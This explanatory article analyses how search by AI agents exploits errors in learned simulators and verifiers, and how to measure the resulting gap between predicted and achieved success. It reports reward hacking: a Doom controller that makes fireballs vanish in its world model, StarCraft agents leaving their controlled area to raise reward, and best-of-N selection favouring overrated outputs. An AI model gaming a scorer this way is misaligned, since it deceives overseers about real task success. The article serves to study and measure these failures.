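# Measuring how far search exploits simulators and verifiers: predicted against achieved success in AI agents

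## What is compared when simulated success is set against real success?

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Some agents only react to what they observe, while others try several plans in software and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The success gap is the difference between the predicted success rate of the chosen plans and their success rate when the agent carries them out. Such gaps can appear wherever people test things in simulation, and roboticists have studied them extensively. Planning agents add a complication because they use the same predictions to select a plan and to rate it. If the agent selects plans because of errors in the predictions, more searching raises the predicted success rate without making the plans work better.

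### From eight plans to one booking

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a trip to a meeting in Lisbon. She wants to arrive the evening before, sleep within walking distance of the venue and spend less than 900 euros. The agent drafts eight plans, including a direct flight with a hotel next door, a cheaper flight with a change in Madrid, and a night bus with a small guesthouse. Some of the fares are non-refundable, so the agent simulates the plans instead of booking all eight to see which one works.

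The agent rehearses its plan in a learned simulator, also called a world model, which is trained to predict what an environment or a person will do next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that work in text: given the current state and a proposed action, the model outputs the web page, terminal output, tool response or user reply that should follow. If a plan begins with a flight search, the simulator generates a results page with invented flights and prices. The agent picks a flight, the simulator generates the payment page, and the exchange continues until the plan ends. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division, in which the agent selects actions to reach a goal and the world model predicts the state that each action leads to.

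A verifier then judges whether the imagined trip meets the request. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts an attempt, such as a test suite, a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge. Here it might be a second language model with the traveller's three conditions in its prompt. One model can also be both simulator and verifier. In *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the world model returns the next state and a 1 or a 0 for whether the task is complete. Coding agents can often run their attempts directly instead of simulating them, and then the search can exploit only the verifier's mistakes.

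The agent scores its eight rehearsals and keeps the plan with the highest score, which is best-of-N selection with N = 8. It runs only that plan on the actual booking site. Nobody learns how the other seven would have gone there, so it is hard to judge later whether the agent chose well.

### Predicted success, achieved success and the gap

For a single task, write $p(a)$ for the success that the simulator or verifier assigns to a candidate $a$, and $g(a)$ for what happens when the agent carries it out: 1 for success, 0 for failure. With N candidates the agent executes the one with the highest predicted success, $\hat{a}_N$. Averages over many tasks give the two quantities to compare:

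$$P_N = \mathbb{E}[\,p(\hat{a}_N)\,], \qquad G_N = \mathbb{E}[\,g(\hat{a}_N)\,].$$

$P_N$ is predicted success, $G_N$ is achieved success, and the success gap is $P_N - G_N$, in percentage points. At N = 1 the agent drafts one plan and executes it, so there is no selection, and any gap at that point comes from the simulator or verifier alone. Subtracting this starting value leaves the search-induced gap:

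$$(P_N - G_N) - (P_1 - G_1).$$

Suppose that for every 100 travellers, the simulator predicts 60 successful trips when the agent drafts a single plan, and 50 trips succeed. When the agent can choose from eight plans, the simulator predicts 90 successes and 55 trips succeed. The success gap grows from 10 points to 35, so the search-induced gap is 25 points. The search still helped despite the wider gap, since five more trips succeeded. A search does harm only if $G_N$ itself falls.

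Robotics has a similar definition. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts the standard version, which defines the sim-to-real gap as a metric's value in simulation minus its value in the real environment. The paper traces the gap to mismatches in what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the environment responds and what counts as reward. Its main example is a mismatch in observation: when users switch from English to Chinese, agents often choose the right tool but copy Chinese words into fields that accept only English. In tests the paper cites, this raises GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5%. A booking agent simulated with English-speaking users but deployed to Chinese-speaking ones would show such a gap without any search. The robotics definition takes the agent's behaviour as fixed and contains no N, whereas the search-induced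 gap isolates what selection adds.

Predicted and achieved success must be measured on the same plans before one is subtracted from the other. In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues recorded the success rate inside the world model, the success rate when the same actions were replayed in the real environment, and the success rate when the agent acted in the real environment from the start. The first two correspond to predicted and achieved success. The third measures how well the agent does without a simulator, so subtracting it from the first can hide plans that fail on replay. Predicted and achieved success must also be on the same scale. Many robot planners output a distance to a goal image instead of a success probability, and an evaluator must convert that distance into success or failure before subtracting.

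### Three ways to search more

The search budget N is how much the agent tries before it commits, and the agent can use it on width, depth or refinement rounds. Width is the number of candidates it compares, eight in the Lisbon case. Depth is how many steps ahead it simulates. A shallow simulation stops at the payment page, while a deeper one continues through the change of planes in Madrid and the hotel's check-in desk. In each refinement round, the agent tries to improve its best plan, for example by swapping the hotel, and simulates it again.

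Real planners mix all three. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied planners that steer simulated robots towards a goal image. Their standard planner runs for 30 rounds. In each round it draws 300 action sequences, each six planning steps long, and keeps the ten with the best predicted outcome, then draws the next round's sequences from around those ten. One plan therefore takes 9,000 evaluations. Since "N = 30" could mean 30 evaluations or 30 rounds of 300, the unit has to be given with the number.

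The three budgets may affect achieved success differently. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first observation and predicted everything after it succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and in 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead, which took six times the computation. But looking further ahead can also make prediction errors more harmful. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) demonstrates this with a fixed model and planning depths of one, two and four steps. Noise in the parts of the prediction relevant to the decision did more harm the deeper the planner looked, while noise in the irrelevant parts did no harm at any depth.

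Replanning differs because the agent acts and observes a real result before planning again. An agent that books the flight and reads the actual confirmation before it turns to hotels has corrected part of its simulator's error. Whether replanning works better than one large search up front depends on the task. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports 67.4% success for a single large search on Push-T, where a simulated pusher slides a T-shaped block into position, against 36.1% for replanning. On PointMaze, a navigation task, replanning with less search did better, with 89.6% success against 77.1%. The single search still did better on Push-T when both methods used the same total amount of search, succeeding in 70 of 144 episodes against 52.

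### An inaccurate simulator and an exploited one

Every learned simulator makes errors. What matters for the search is whether the errors change which plan wins.

Suppose the Lisbon simulator omits the same 40-euro charge from all eight totals. The traveller may end up over budget, but the order of the plans by price does not change. The simulator is inaccurate, but the search has not exploited it. Now suppose the simulator has learned from old records that a guesthouse near the venue always has rooms, though the guesthouse closed last winter. Only the sixth plan uses it. In simulation that plan is cheap, close and available, and the search chooses it because of the error. The search has then exploited the simulator, even though this error may well be smaller on average than the first, since it affects only one plan in eight.

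Jia and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Their planner minimises a predicted cost, which equals the cost of the real outcome plus a prediction error:

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a).$$

The error $\epsilon$ affects the planner's choice only through the part that varies between candidates, since any part they all share drops out of the comparison. When the varying part is small compared with the true differences between good and bad plans, the planner picks something close to the best plan available. When it is large, the planner mostly picks the plan whose cost is most underestimated, and a wider search mainly lowers the predicted cost. This happens even if the errors average out to zero, because picking the highest-rated candidate favours those that are overrated. In one example, a simulated robot arm had to open a door. The model rated the planner's chosen action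 above a known solution and predicted that the door would open, but it stopped half open. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the board game Diplomacy, where the predicted gain of the chosen move grew with the number of candidates but the realised gain did not.

An agent can exploit a simulator or verifier without intending to. A search that takes the plan with the highest of eight scores will pick one that was scored too high by mistake as readily as one that is good. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a case from early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards were climbing, and the researchers took this for progress. When they watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area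 in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the reward and, as Dharna and colleagues point out, does not distinguish between playing the simulation and using a quirk of the software around it.

### Where success counts

"Real" success is success as measured by whatever a study treats as authoritative, also known as the ground truth. This is seldom the physical world, so a model's predictions and the "reality" researchers check them against may both be software. Jia and colleagues use a physics simulator that they trust. Ni and colleagues use the Diplomacy rules engine, with six opponents that all run the same fixed program, trained to imitate human players. For coding agents, the ground truth is often a set of hidden tests.

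To find out whether a planner overlooked a better option, someone has to go back to the start and carry out the options it rejected. Jia and colleagues did this for 115,200 candidate plans, each from its task's exact starting state, which no physical robot lab could do. Ni and colleagues also worked with trading records from Polymarket, a real betting market. Those records contain what happened after each actual trade, but no engine exists that could determine what would have happened after a trade nobody made. Their rules engine for Diplomacy can work out what would have followed a different move, and it exactly reproduced 99.7% of 33,279 recorded human games, which gives some reason to trust it.

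The drawback is that achieved success doesn't measure anything the chosen ground truth leaves out. For the Lisbon trip, an evaluator could count a confirmed booking on a test copy of the site, a confirmed booking on the live site, or a traveller who turns up on time and has no complaints. The same eight plans could produce a different success gap under each standard. Whichever standard the evaluator uses, its results must be unavailable to the search and must not influence which plan is selected. A check that meets this condition is a held-out check, but it becomes another verifier if the agent can use its results to select plans.

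### An early measurement in the game of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains a well-known early table of this comparison. It uses a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a maximum of 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the task.

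Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and a second, recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The second network could then stand in for the game, and they evolved a small controller with 1,088 adjustable weights inside it. According to the later version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), each generation held 64 controllers, and each was ranked by its average survival time over 16 runs from different random starts. The controller played the actual game only after training, for 100 games.

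The experiment varied one setting of the simulator, its temperature. The simulator draws what comes next from a probability distribution that the recurrent network outputs. The draws are nearly deterministic at low temperature, and raising it makes them more random, so that fireballs move less predictably and the player sometimes dies by chance. In the table, the figure after ± is the spread, and the last column is the virtual score minus the actual score.

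| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Gap (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the actual game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time had 820. The controllers with near-perfect scores in the model were therefore no better than random play in the game, and the best controller in the game came from a model in which it survived less than half the maximum time. At 1.15 the gap is negative because Ha and Schmidhuber had made the simulator noisier and harder than the game, and a controller that coped with the noise did better without it. Too much noise also hurts performance, and at 1.30 both scores are lower.

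Ha and Schmidhuber describe a clear case of exploitation, though not everything in the table is necessarily exploitation. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it moved to make the fireball vanish. Neither trick is possible in Doom. The controller also received the recurrent network's internal state as an input, which amounts to reading the game engine's memory while playing, and this made such tricks easier to find.

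The gap in the top row has another cause, though. At temperature 0.10 the model gets stuck in a state without fireballs, where the monsters never fire whatever the player does, so almost any controller survives to the end. This error affects all plans alike and gives the search no basis for choosing between them, which is consistent with an actual score close to that of random play. The table also varies the simulator while keeping the search procedure the same, so it contains success gaps, in time steps, but no search-induced gap. Choosing by virtual score alone would have selected the worst of the five temperatures. Only scores from the actual game identified 1.15 as the best, so the 1,092 was itself selected on real results and probably overstates the method's performance a little.

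Researchers now make the same comparison for language-model agents. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent do household tasks from the text game ALFWorld inside a simulator that was itself a prompted language model. The agent succeeded 97% of the time in the simulator, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the game, the success rate was 3%.

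## Why does predicted success rise faster than achieved success as candidates are added?

A larger search finds more good attempts and more overrated ones. Both raise predicted success, but only the good ones raise achieved success. The type of scoring error determines how wide the gap becomes and whether achieved success eventually falls. Scores may be noisy but right on average, pass a fixed share of wrong attempts, or be least accurate at the top of their range.

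### Noisy scores and the optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent drafts several plans, rehearses each one 25 times in a simulator, and scores it by the share of rehearsals that succeed. Assume for now that the simulator is right on average. If a plan works half the time, its score will still typically be off by about 10 percentage points, as with 25 coin tosses. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, and that score has probably benefited more from luck than the others have.

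*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. A decision maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one will, on average, get less than that estimate. In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. This average disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, because errors then change the choice less often. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation mistake.) At two standard deviations, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the estimate for the chosen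 option is still too high on average.

For an agent, the useful version of this result has an explicit N. Let the plans' true success rates vary around their mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, and let the scores miss the true rates by an independent error with standard deviation $e$, both following a normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Write $\kappa_N$ for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest score lies on average $\kappa_N$ standard deviations above the mean, so predicted success is

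$$P_N = \mu + \kappa_N\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

Only part of a high score reflects a good plan. On average it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between plans, which gives

$$G_N = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\kappa_N\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies a version of this model to systems that rewrite their own instructions.

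If true differences are $s = 5$ points and the error is $e = 10$ points, which is what 25 rehearsals give, the true share is 25/125, or one fifth. With four plans, $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$, so the predicted gain from selection is 11.5 points and the achieved gain is 2.3. With sixteen plans, $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$, and the gains are 19.8 and 4.0 points. If the average plan succeeds half of the time, predicted success rises from 50% to 61.5% with four plans and 69.8% with sixteen, while achieved success rises from 50% to 52.3% and 54.0%. Search never lowers achieved success in this model, but predicted success rises five times as fast.

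Predicted and achieved success both grow slowly, since $\kappa_N$ is only about 2.5 at N = 100 and 3.2 at N = 1,000. The common approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is inaccurate when there are few candidates. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of 1.03.

The agent can also divide its rehearsals differently. Rehearsing four plans 100 times each takes 400 rehearsals, the same as rehearsing sixteen plans 25 times each. With 100 rehearsals per plan, the error halves to 5 points, so selecting among the four plans gives a predicted gain of 7.3 points and an achieved gain of 3.6. The achieved gain is almost as large as with sixteen plans, and the gap between predicted and achieved gain is less than 4 points instead of nearly 16.

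Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before relying on it. In the example with sixteen plans, multiplying the winner's lead by one fifth reduces the prediction from 19.8 points to 4.0, which is what the plan delivers. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking corrects the prediction without changing the choice, but it can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A plan that scores 20 points above average with an error of 10 shrinks to 4 points, while one that scores 12 above average with an error of 5 shrinks to 6 points and becomes the better choice. To apply this correction, the agent has to know $e$. It can estimate the random error in a score by rehearsing the plan repeatedly, but this won't expose a simulator's misjudgement of a particular plan, which recurs in every rehearsal.

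### Verifiers that accept or reject

Many verifiers only accept or reject an attempt, without scoring it. A coding agent, for instance, may write N programs and submit one that passes its tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often such an agent succeeds if it picks at random among the accepted attempts. If the verifier accepts none, the agent submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

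Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is correct, $\tau$ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and $f$ the false positive rate. The letter $s$ now takes a new meaning, the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt at all:

$$a = \tau p, \qquad s = a + f(1-p).$$

Here $a$ is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted. The verifier rejects all N attempts with probability $(1-s)^N$, so it accepts at least one with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. This is predicted success, because the verifier counts whatever it accepts as a success. An accepted attempt is correct with probability $a/s$, known as the verifier's precision, no matter how many others the verifier accepted. Multiplying the two gives achieved success:

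$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The formula also holds for an agent that stops at its first accepted attempt, since that attempt is as likely to be correct as an accepted attempt picked at random. It assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps writing near-copies of one program.

The table uses $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, which gives $a = 0.18$ and $s = 0.26$. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N attempts is correct, whether or not the agent submits it.

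| N | Coverage | Some attempt accepted ($P_N$) | Submitted attempt correct ($G_N$) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 18% | 8 |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 66% | 29 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 69% | 31 |

In every row, 31% of the accepted attempts are wrong. The gap between predicted and achieved success grows from 8 to 29 points because the agent submits an attempt for 95 of every 100 tasks instead of 26. A widening gap in points therefore does not prove that a larger search finds worse errors in the verifier.

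The ratio of achieved to predicted success shows this by staying at 69% throughout, but readers given only the ratio would not see that wrong submissions rise from 8 to 29 per 100 tasks. The ratio is also not always constant. In the example with noisy scores, it falls from 100% with one plan to 85% with four and 77% with sixteen, while the gain in achieved success stays at one fifth of the gain in predicted success. If an evaluator reports $P_N$ and $G_N$ separately at each N, readers can work out whichever comparison they need.

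$S_N$ cannot exceed $a/s$, however many attempts the agent makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model therefore cannot catch up with a strong one by resampling, even with an infinite budget, if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted attempts. In the example, a model that solves 70% of the tasks on its first attempt would always stay ahead.

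The ceiling depends on the agent as well as on the verifier. With the same $\tau$ and $f$, it is 90% on tasks the agent solves half of the time and 32% on tasks it solves one time in twenty. Only a verifier with no false positives, such as a proof checker, raises it to 100%. Such a verifier can reject some correct attempts without lowering the ceiling, because the agent can make more attempts.

When a workload mixes easy and hard tasks, as real ones do, the share of wrong submissions grows with N. The verifier accepts attempts at easy tasks early, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where an accepted attempt is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on the programming benchmark HumanEval+. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on the easy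 tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

With these values, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% for programs that first pass on the second attempt and 58% for those that first pass on the third. Achieved success still rises with every attempt, from 56% towards 72%, so resampling hurts only if submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting nothing. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this model is to give up after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best policy is to give up after one.

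### Keeping the top score

Learned reward models and language-model judges usually give a score, and the agent keeps the attempt that scores highest. To see what this does, line up all the attempts an agent might make from the lowest score to the highest, and let $r(u)$ be the average true success of attempts at position $u$, where 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 the top. If no two attempts tie, the best of N sits on average at position N/(N+1), and

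$$G_N = \int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

With N = 9 the winner sits on average at the 90th percentile, and with N = 99 at the 99th. As the search grows, achieved success depends on a smaller and smaller fraction of attempts, those with the highest scores. Iyengar proves that achieved success tends to the verifier's precision at the very top of the score range, provided that precision has a limit there. This limit may be higher or lower than the average precision $a/s$. If 95% of the programs that a judge scores nine out of ten are correct, but only 40% of those it scores ten, a large search will shift from selecting nines to selecting tens as it grows.

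Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce five outputs. Each has a true reward, which is its actual quality from 0 to 1, and a score that is supposed to match that reward.

| Output | Probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
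| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The scores are close to correct for a, b and c, which make up 96% of the model's outputs. The average error on a random output is only about 0.05, so the scorer would do well in an ordinary accuracy test. Its large errors are on d and e, which are rare, poor outputs that get the highest scores.

Let $F_i$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output $i$. For $i$ to win, all N draws must score at most as high as $i$, and they must not all score lower, so it wins with probability $F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N$. Averaging the scores and the true rewards with these probabilities gives:

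| N | Predicted reward | Achieved reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Up to N = 8, the search mainly replaces a and b with c, the best output. Beyond that, it increasingly selects d and e instead of c. The chance that e appears at least once rises from 4% with eight draws to 72% with 256, and the search selects e whenever it appears. Compared with a single draw, the agent still does slightly better at N = 64 but does worse at N = 256. Predicted reward rises throughout, so the scores alone don't show that achieved reward has peaked.

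The outcome depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges. Wahi's second scorer is accurate on outputs b, d and e and nearly accurate on c, but it gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. Achieved reward therefore falls from the first added draw, from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four.

### When more candidates lower achieved success

Extra candidates cannot lower achieved success if true success never falls as the score rises, however inflated the scores are. This condition holds in the model with noisy scores, because a higher score always means a better plan on average. But if true success falls at the very top of the score range, each additional candidate beyond some N lowers achieved success.

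Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four shapes for the curve of achieved reward: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. In their analysis, the shape depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the score at each end of the score's range. The slope at the top determines what happens in very large searches, but the slope at the bottom is a less reliable guide. Under Wahi's second scorer, true reward rises with the score over the lower half of the range, yet adding a second candidate already lowers achieved reward.

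The curve turns at most once if the true reward turns at most once as the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues also state that this holds for any bounded true reward, which is too general. As a counterexample, suppose that one attempt in a million gets the top score and is correct, one in a thousand gets the next-highest score and is wrong, 30% score below those and are correct, and the rest score lowest and are wrong. Achieved success is then 30% with one candidate, 96% with ten, 5% with 3,000 and almost 100% with ten million. An evaluator who has seen one peak can't rule out another turn with more candidates unless they know something about the top scores.

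In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a scorer that was exactly right except among the top scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Achieved reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates, N, grew. They also tested a softer rule that picks among the N answers at random but favours high scores. Even when only the top 5% of scores were faulty, this rule gave 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer, starting at about N = 50. They needed a sample of true rewards to tune the rule.

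*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds a scorer's error on selected attempts using only $\varepsilon$, its root-mean-square error on ordinary attempts. Best-of-N selection can make any particular attempt at most N times as likely, because the attempt must first appear among the N draws. The mean squared error on the selected attempts is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and their average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

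Suppose one attempt in sixteen is scored 20 points too high and the rest are scored correctly. Then $\varepsilon$ is 5 points, and the average attempt's score is only 1.25 points too high. If the overrated attempts always outscore the rest, a search over sixteen candidates selects one of them 64% of the time. The selected attempt's score is then about 13 points too high on average, compared with the bound of 20.

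The main result of Huang and colleagues bounds how far best-of-N selection falls short of a good reference policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is larger the rarer good attempts are. The first term shrinks as the search becomes more likely to include a good attempt. The second grows as the search reaches rarer attempts, on which the scorer may be badly wrong. The bound is lowest at some intermediate N, but an upper bound can't show that any loss occurs, and a scorer that adds the same amount to every score has a positive $\varepsilon$ and causes none. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove that for any N above a small minimum there are cases in which the loss really is about as large as the second term. Their theorems establish that too many candidates can hurt, and how badly, but they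 do not imply that this happens with every imperfect scorer.

They also propose a more cautious rule, which picks an attempt at random but gives more weight to higher scores. A parameter limits how strongly the rule may favour any single attempt. The rule's guarantee does not get worse as N grows, but achieved success can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best setting of the parameter depends on the scorer's error, which the agent may not know.

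### Why more judges may not help

If one judge is unreliable, an agent can average the scores of several. This removes only the errors that the judges make independently. Split the error variance of a single judge into a part that all judges share when they look at the same attempt and a part that differs from judge to judge. With J judges, the variance of the average score's error is

$$e_J^2 = e_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{e_{\text{own}}^2}{J}.$$

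In the earlier example with sixteen plans, using a single judge with an error of 10 points gave a predicted gain of 19.8 points and an achieved gain of 4.0. Averaging nine judges with independent errors would lower the predicted gain to 10.6 and raise the achieved gain to 7.4. If half of the error variance is shared, nine judges would give a predicted gain of 15.9 and an achieved gain of 4.9. Even an unlimited number would give a predicted gain of 15.3 and an achieved gain of only 5.1.

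Judges share an error when they all overrate the same plan. In the Lisbon case, three language models trained on the same old records would all predict that the closed guesthouse has rooms, and their agreement would make the plan look safer than it is. Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. Wahi notes that the judges on a varied panel can all favour long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation against the panel can expose these shared biases.

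Majority voting can even lower the ceiling on achieved success. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of the wrong answers are plausible enough that three out of four judge calls accept them, while only one call in twenty accepts the others. A single call then accepts 47% of the wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts all the plausible ones. Suppose also that 40% of all answers are correct, and that every judge call accepts the same 90% of these. Voting then accepts more wrong answers but no more correct ones, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

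In general, extra votes lower the ceiling if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. If each correct answer in the example instead had a 60% chance of passing a single call, a majority vote over many calls would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers would also pass. Iyengar found that extra votes from real language-model judges made almost no difference on a set of mathematics problems but helped on a set of science questions.

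## How is the gap tracked as the search grows?

To track the gap, an evaluator runs the search at several budgets, carries out the plans the search selects, and plots predicted and achieved success side by side. These runs are necessary because the evaluator rarely knows in advance which attempts a simulator or verifier overrates, and so can't calculate where achieved success will stop rising.

### From one set of candidates to two curves

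When the budget is width, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the agent, its settings and the tasks, and write down the list of tasks before seeing any results.
2. Choose budgets that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Include N = 1, because the search-induced gap starts there.
3. For each task, generate as many candidates as the largest budget requires, and save them all with their scores.
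4. For every smaller budget N, look only at the first N saved candidates and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Record that score as the prediction.
6. Carry out the chosen candidate from the task's starting state, and use a held-out check to decide whether it succeeded.
7. Average over tasks, plot $P_N$ and $G_N$ with intervals, and mark the budget beyond which $P_N$ rises and $G_N$ does not.

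When the agent reuses saved candidates, N = 8 and N = 16 share the first eight, so only the added ones can change the choice. If it generated new candidates for each budget, some of the difference between the two would be due to chance. Reuse also reduces the number of real trials, because the same candidate is often chosen at several budgets. With budgets of 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75, the agent carries out an average of 3.7 plans per task instead of six.

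The order in which the agent generated its candidates is arbitrary, though. An evaluator who knows the real outcome of every saved candidate can average over all possible subsets of size N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the formula. Rank the K saved candidates from the lowest score to the highest, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the candidate at rank $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

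$$G_N = \sum_{j=N}^{K} w_j\, y_j, \qquad w_j = \binom{j-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{N}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the share of subsets in which candidate $j$ has the highest score. Suppose there are four candidates, and only the two in the middle of the ranking succeed. A single draw succeeds half of the time. Of the six possible pairs, three contain the top-ranked failure and the other three have a successful top candidate, so $G_2$ is also 50%. $G_3$ is 25% and $G_4$ is zero. Replacing the outcomes with the scores gives $P_N$. This method needs $K$ real outcomes per task, which is practical with hidden tests but rarely with people or robots.

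On a saved set of candidates, $P_N$ can never fall, because adding candidates cannot lower the highest score. Where to put the mark therefore depends on $G_N$. A noisy curve always has a highest point, and an evaluator who picks that point after seeing the curve will exaggerate the drop that follows. Gui and colleagues count a decline only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the largest budget, adjusted for the choice of peak, lies entirely above zero. They compute the interval by resampling whole prompts, each with all its candidates, because the points on the curve share candidates. If the interval includes zero, the curve may have levelled off or there may be too little data to tell.

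If an agent replans, the evaluator has to run full episodes separately at each search budget. After the first decision, an agent that chose among five candidates may be in a different situation from one that chose among 75, so the candidates saved in one run do not apply to the other. $P_N$ can also fall as N grows in such runs, because it averages over different situations at each N.

### Depth, refinement rounds and sharper selection

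A single search is enough to track the gap across refinement rounds, because the evaluator saves the planner's best plan after every round and runs each one from the same starting state. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) did this for a planner that repeatedly resamples around its best plans. On a task called Wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, the number of rounds in the standard planner that Jia and colleagues studied. The model's predicted cost fell throughout, while the cost in the trusted simulator rose after round 11.

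Achieved results may also level off. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a gradient-based planner from 720 states. The error of the executed plans fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then rose slightly to 23.4 by step 90, although the predicted error fell further over those 80 steps. Meanwhile, the amount by which the model underestimated the error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

Measuring the effect of depth requires a new search at each depth, because a planner that looks five steps ahead ranks plans differently from one that looks thirty ahead. The model and the number of candidates should stay the same. A deeper plan also adds up rewards over more steps, so the evaluator has to compare prediction and outcome over the same stretch of time. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) does this by adding the model's estimate of the return after the last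 simulated step to each prediction, then subtracting the return the agent went on to receive. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a depth of ten steps, depending on the planner, and by 2.41 to 2.56 at thirty. Most of the gap was therefore already present at the shallowest depth. The increase may partly reflect a difference in models, because the ten-step figures pool more of them.

A drop in achieved success at greater depth may have causes other than exploitation. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best depth on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the usual setting of six. But a fixed number of samples covers the possible 20-step plans much more thinly than the six-step ones, so a weaker search could also explain some of the loss. Too little depth can also lead a model to rank bad plans above good ones.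 *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* scored an expert's actions against 100 random sequences with a goal 20 steps away. On average, about a third of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the model imagined only five steps, and none did when it imagined all 20.

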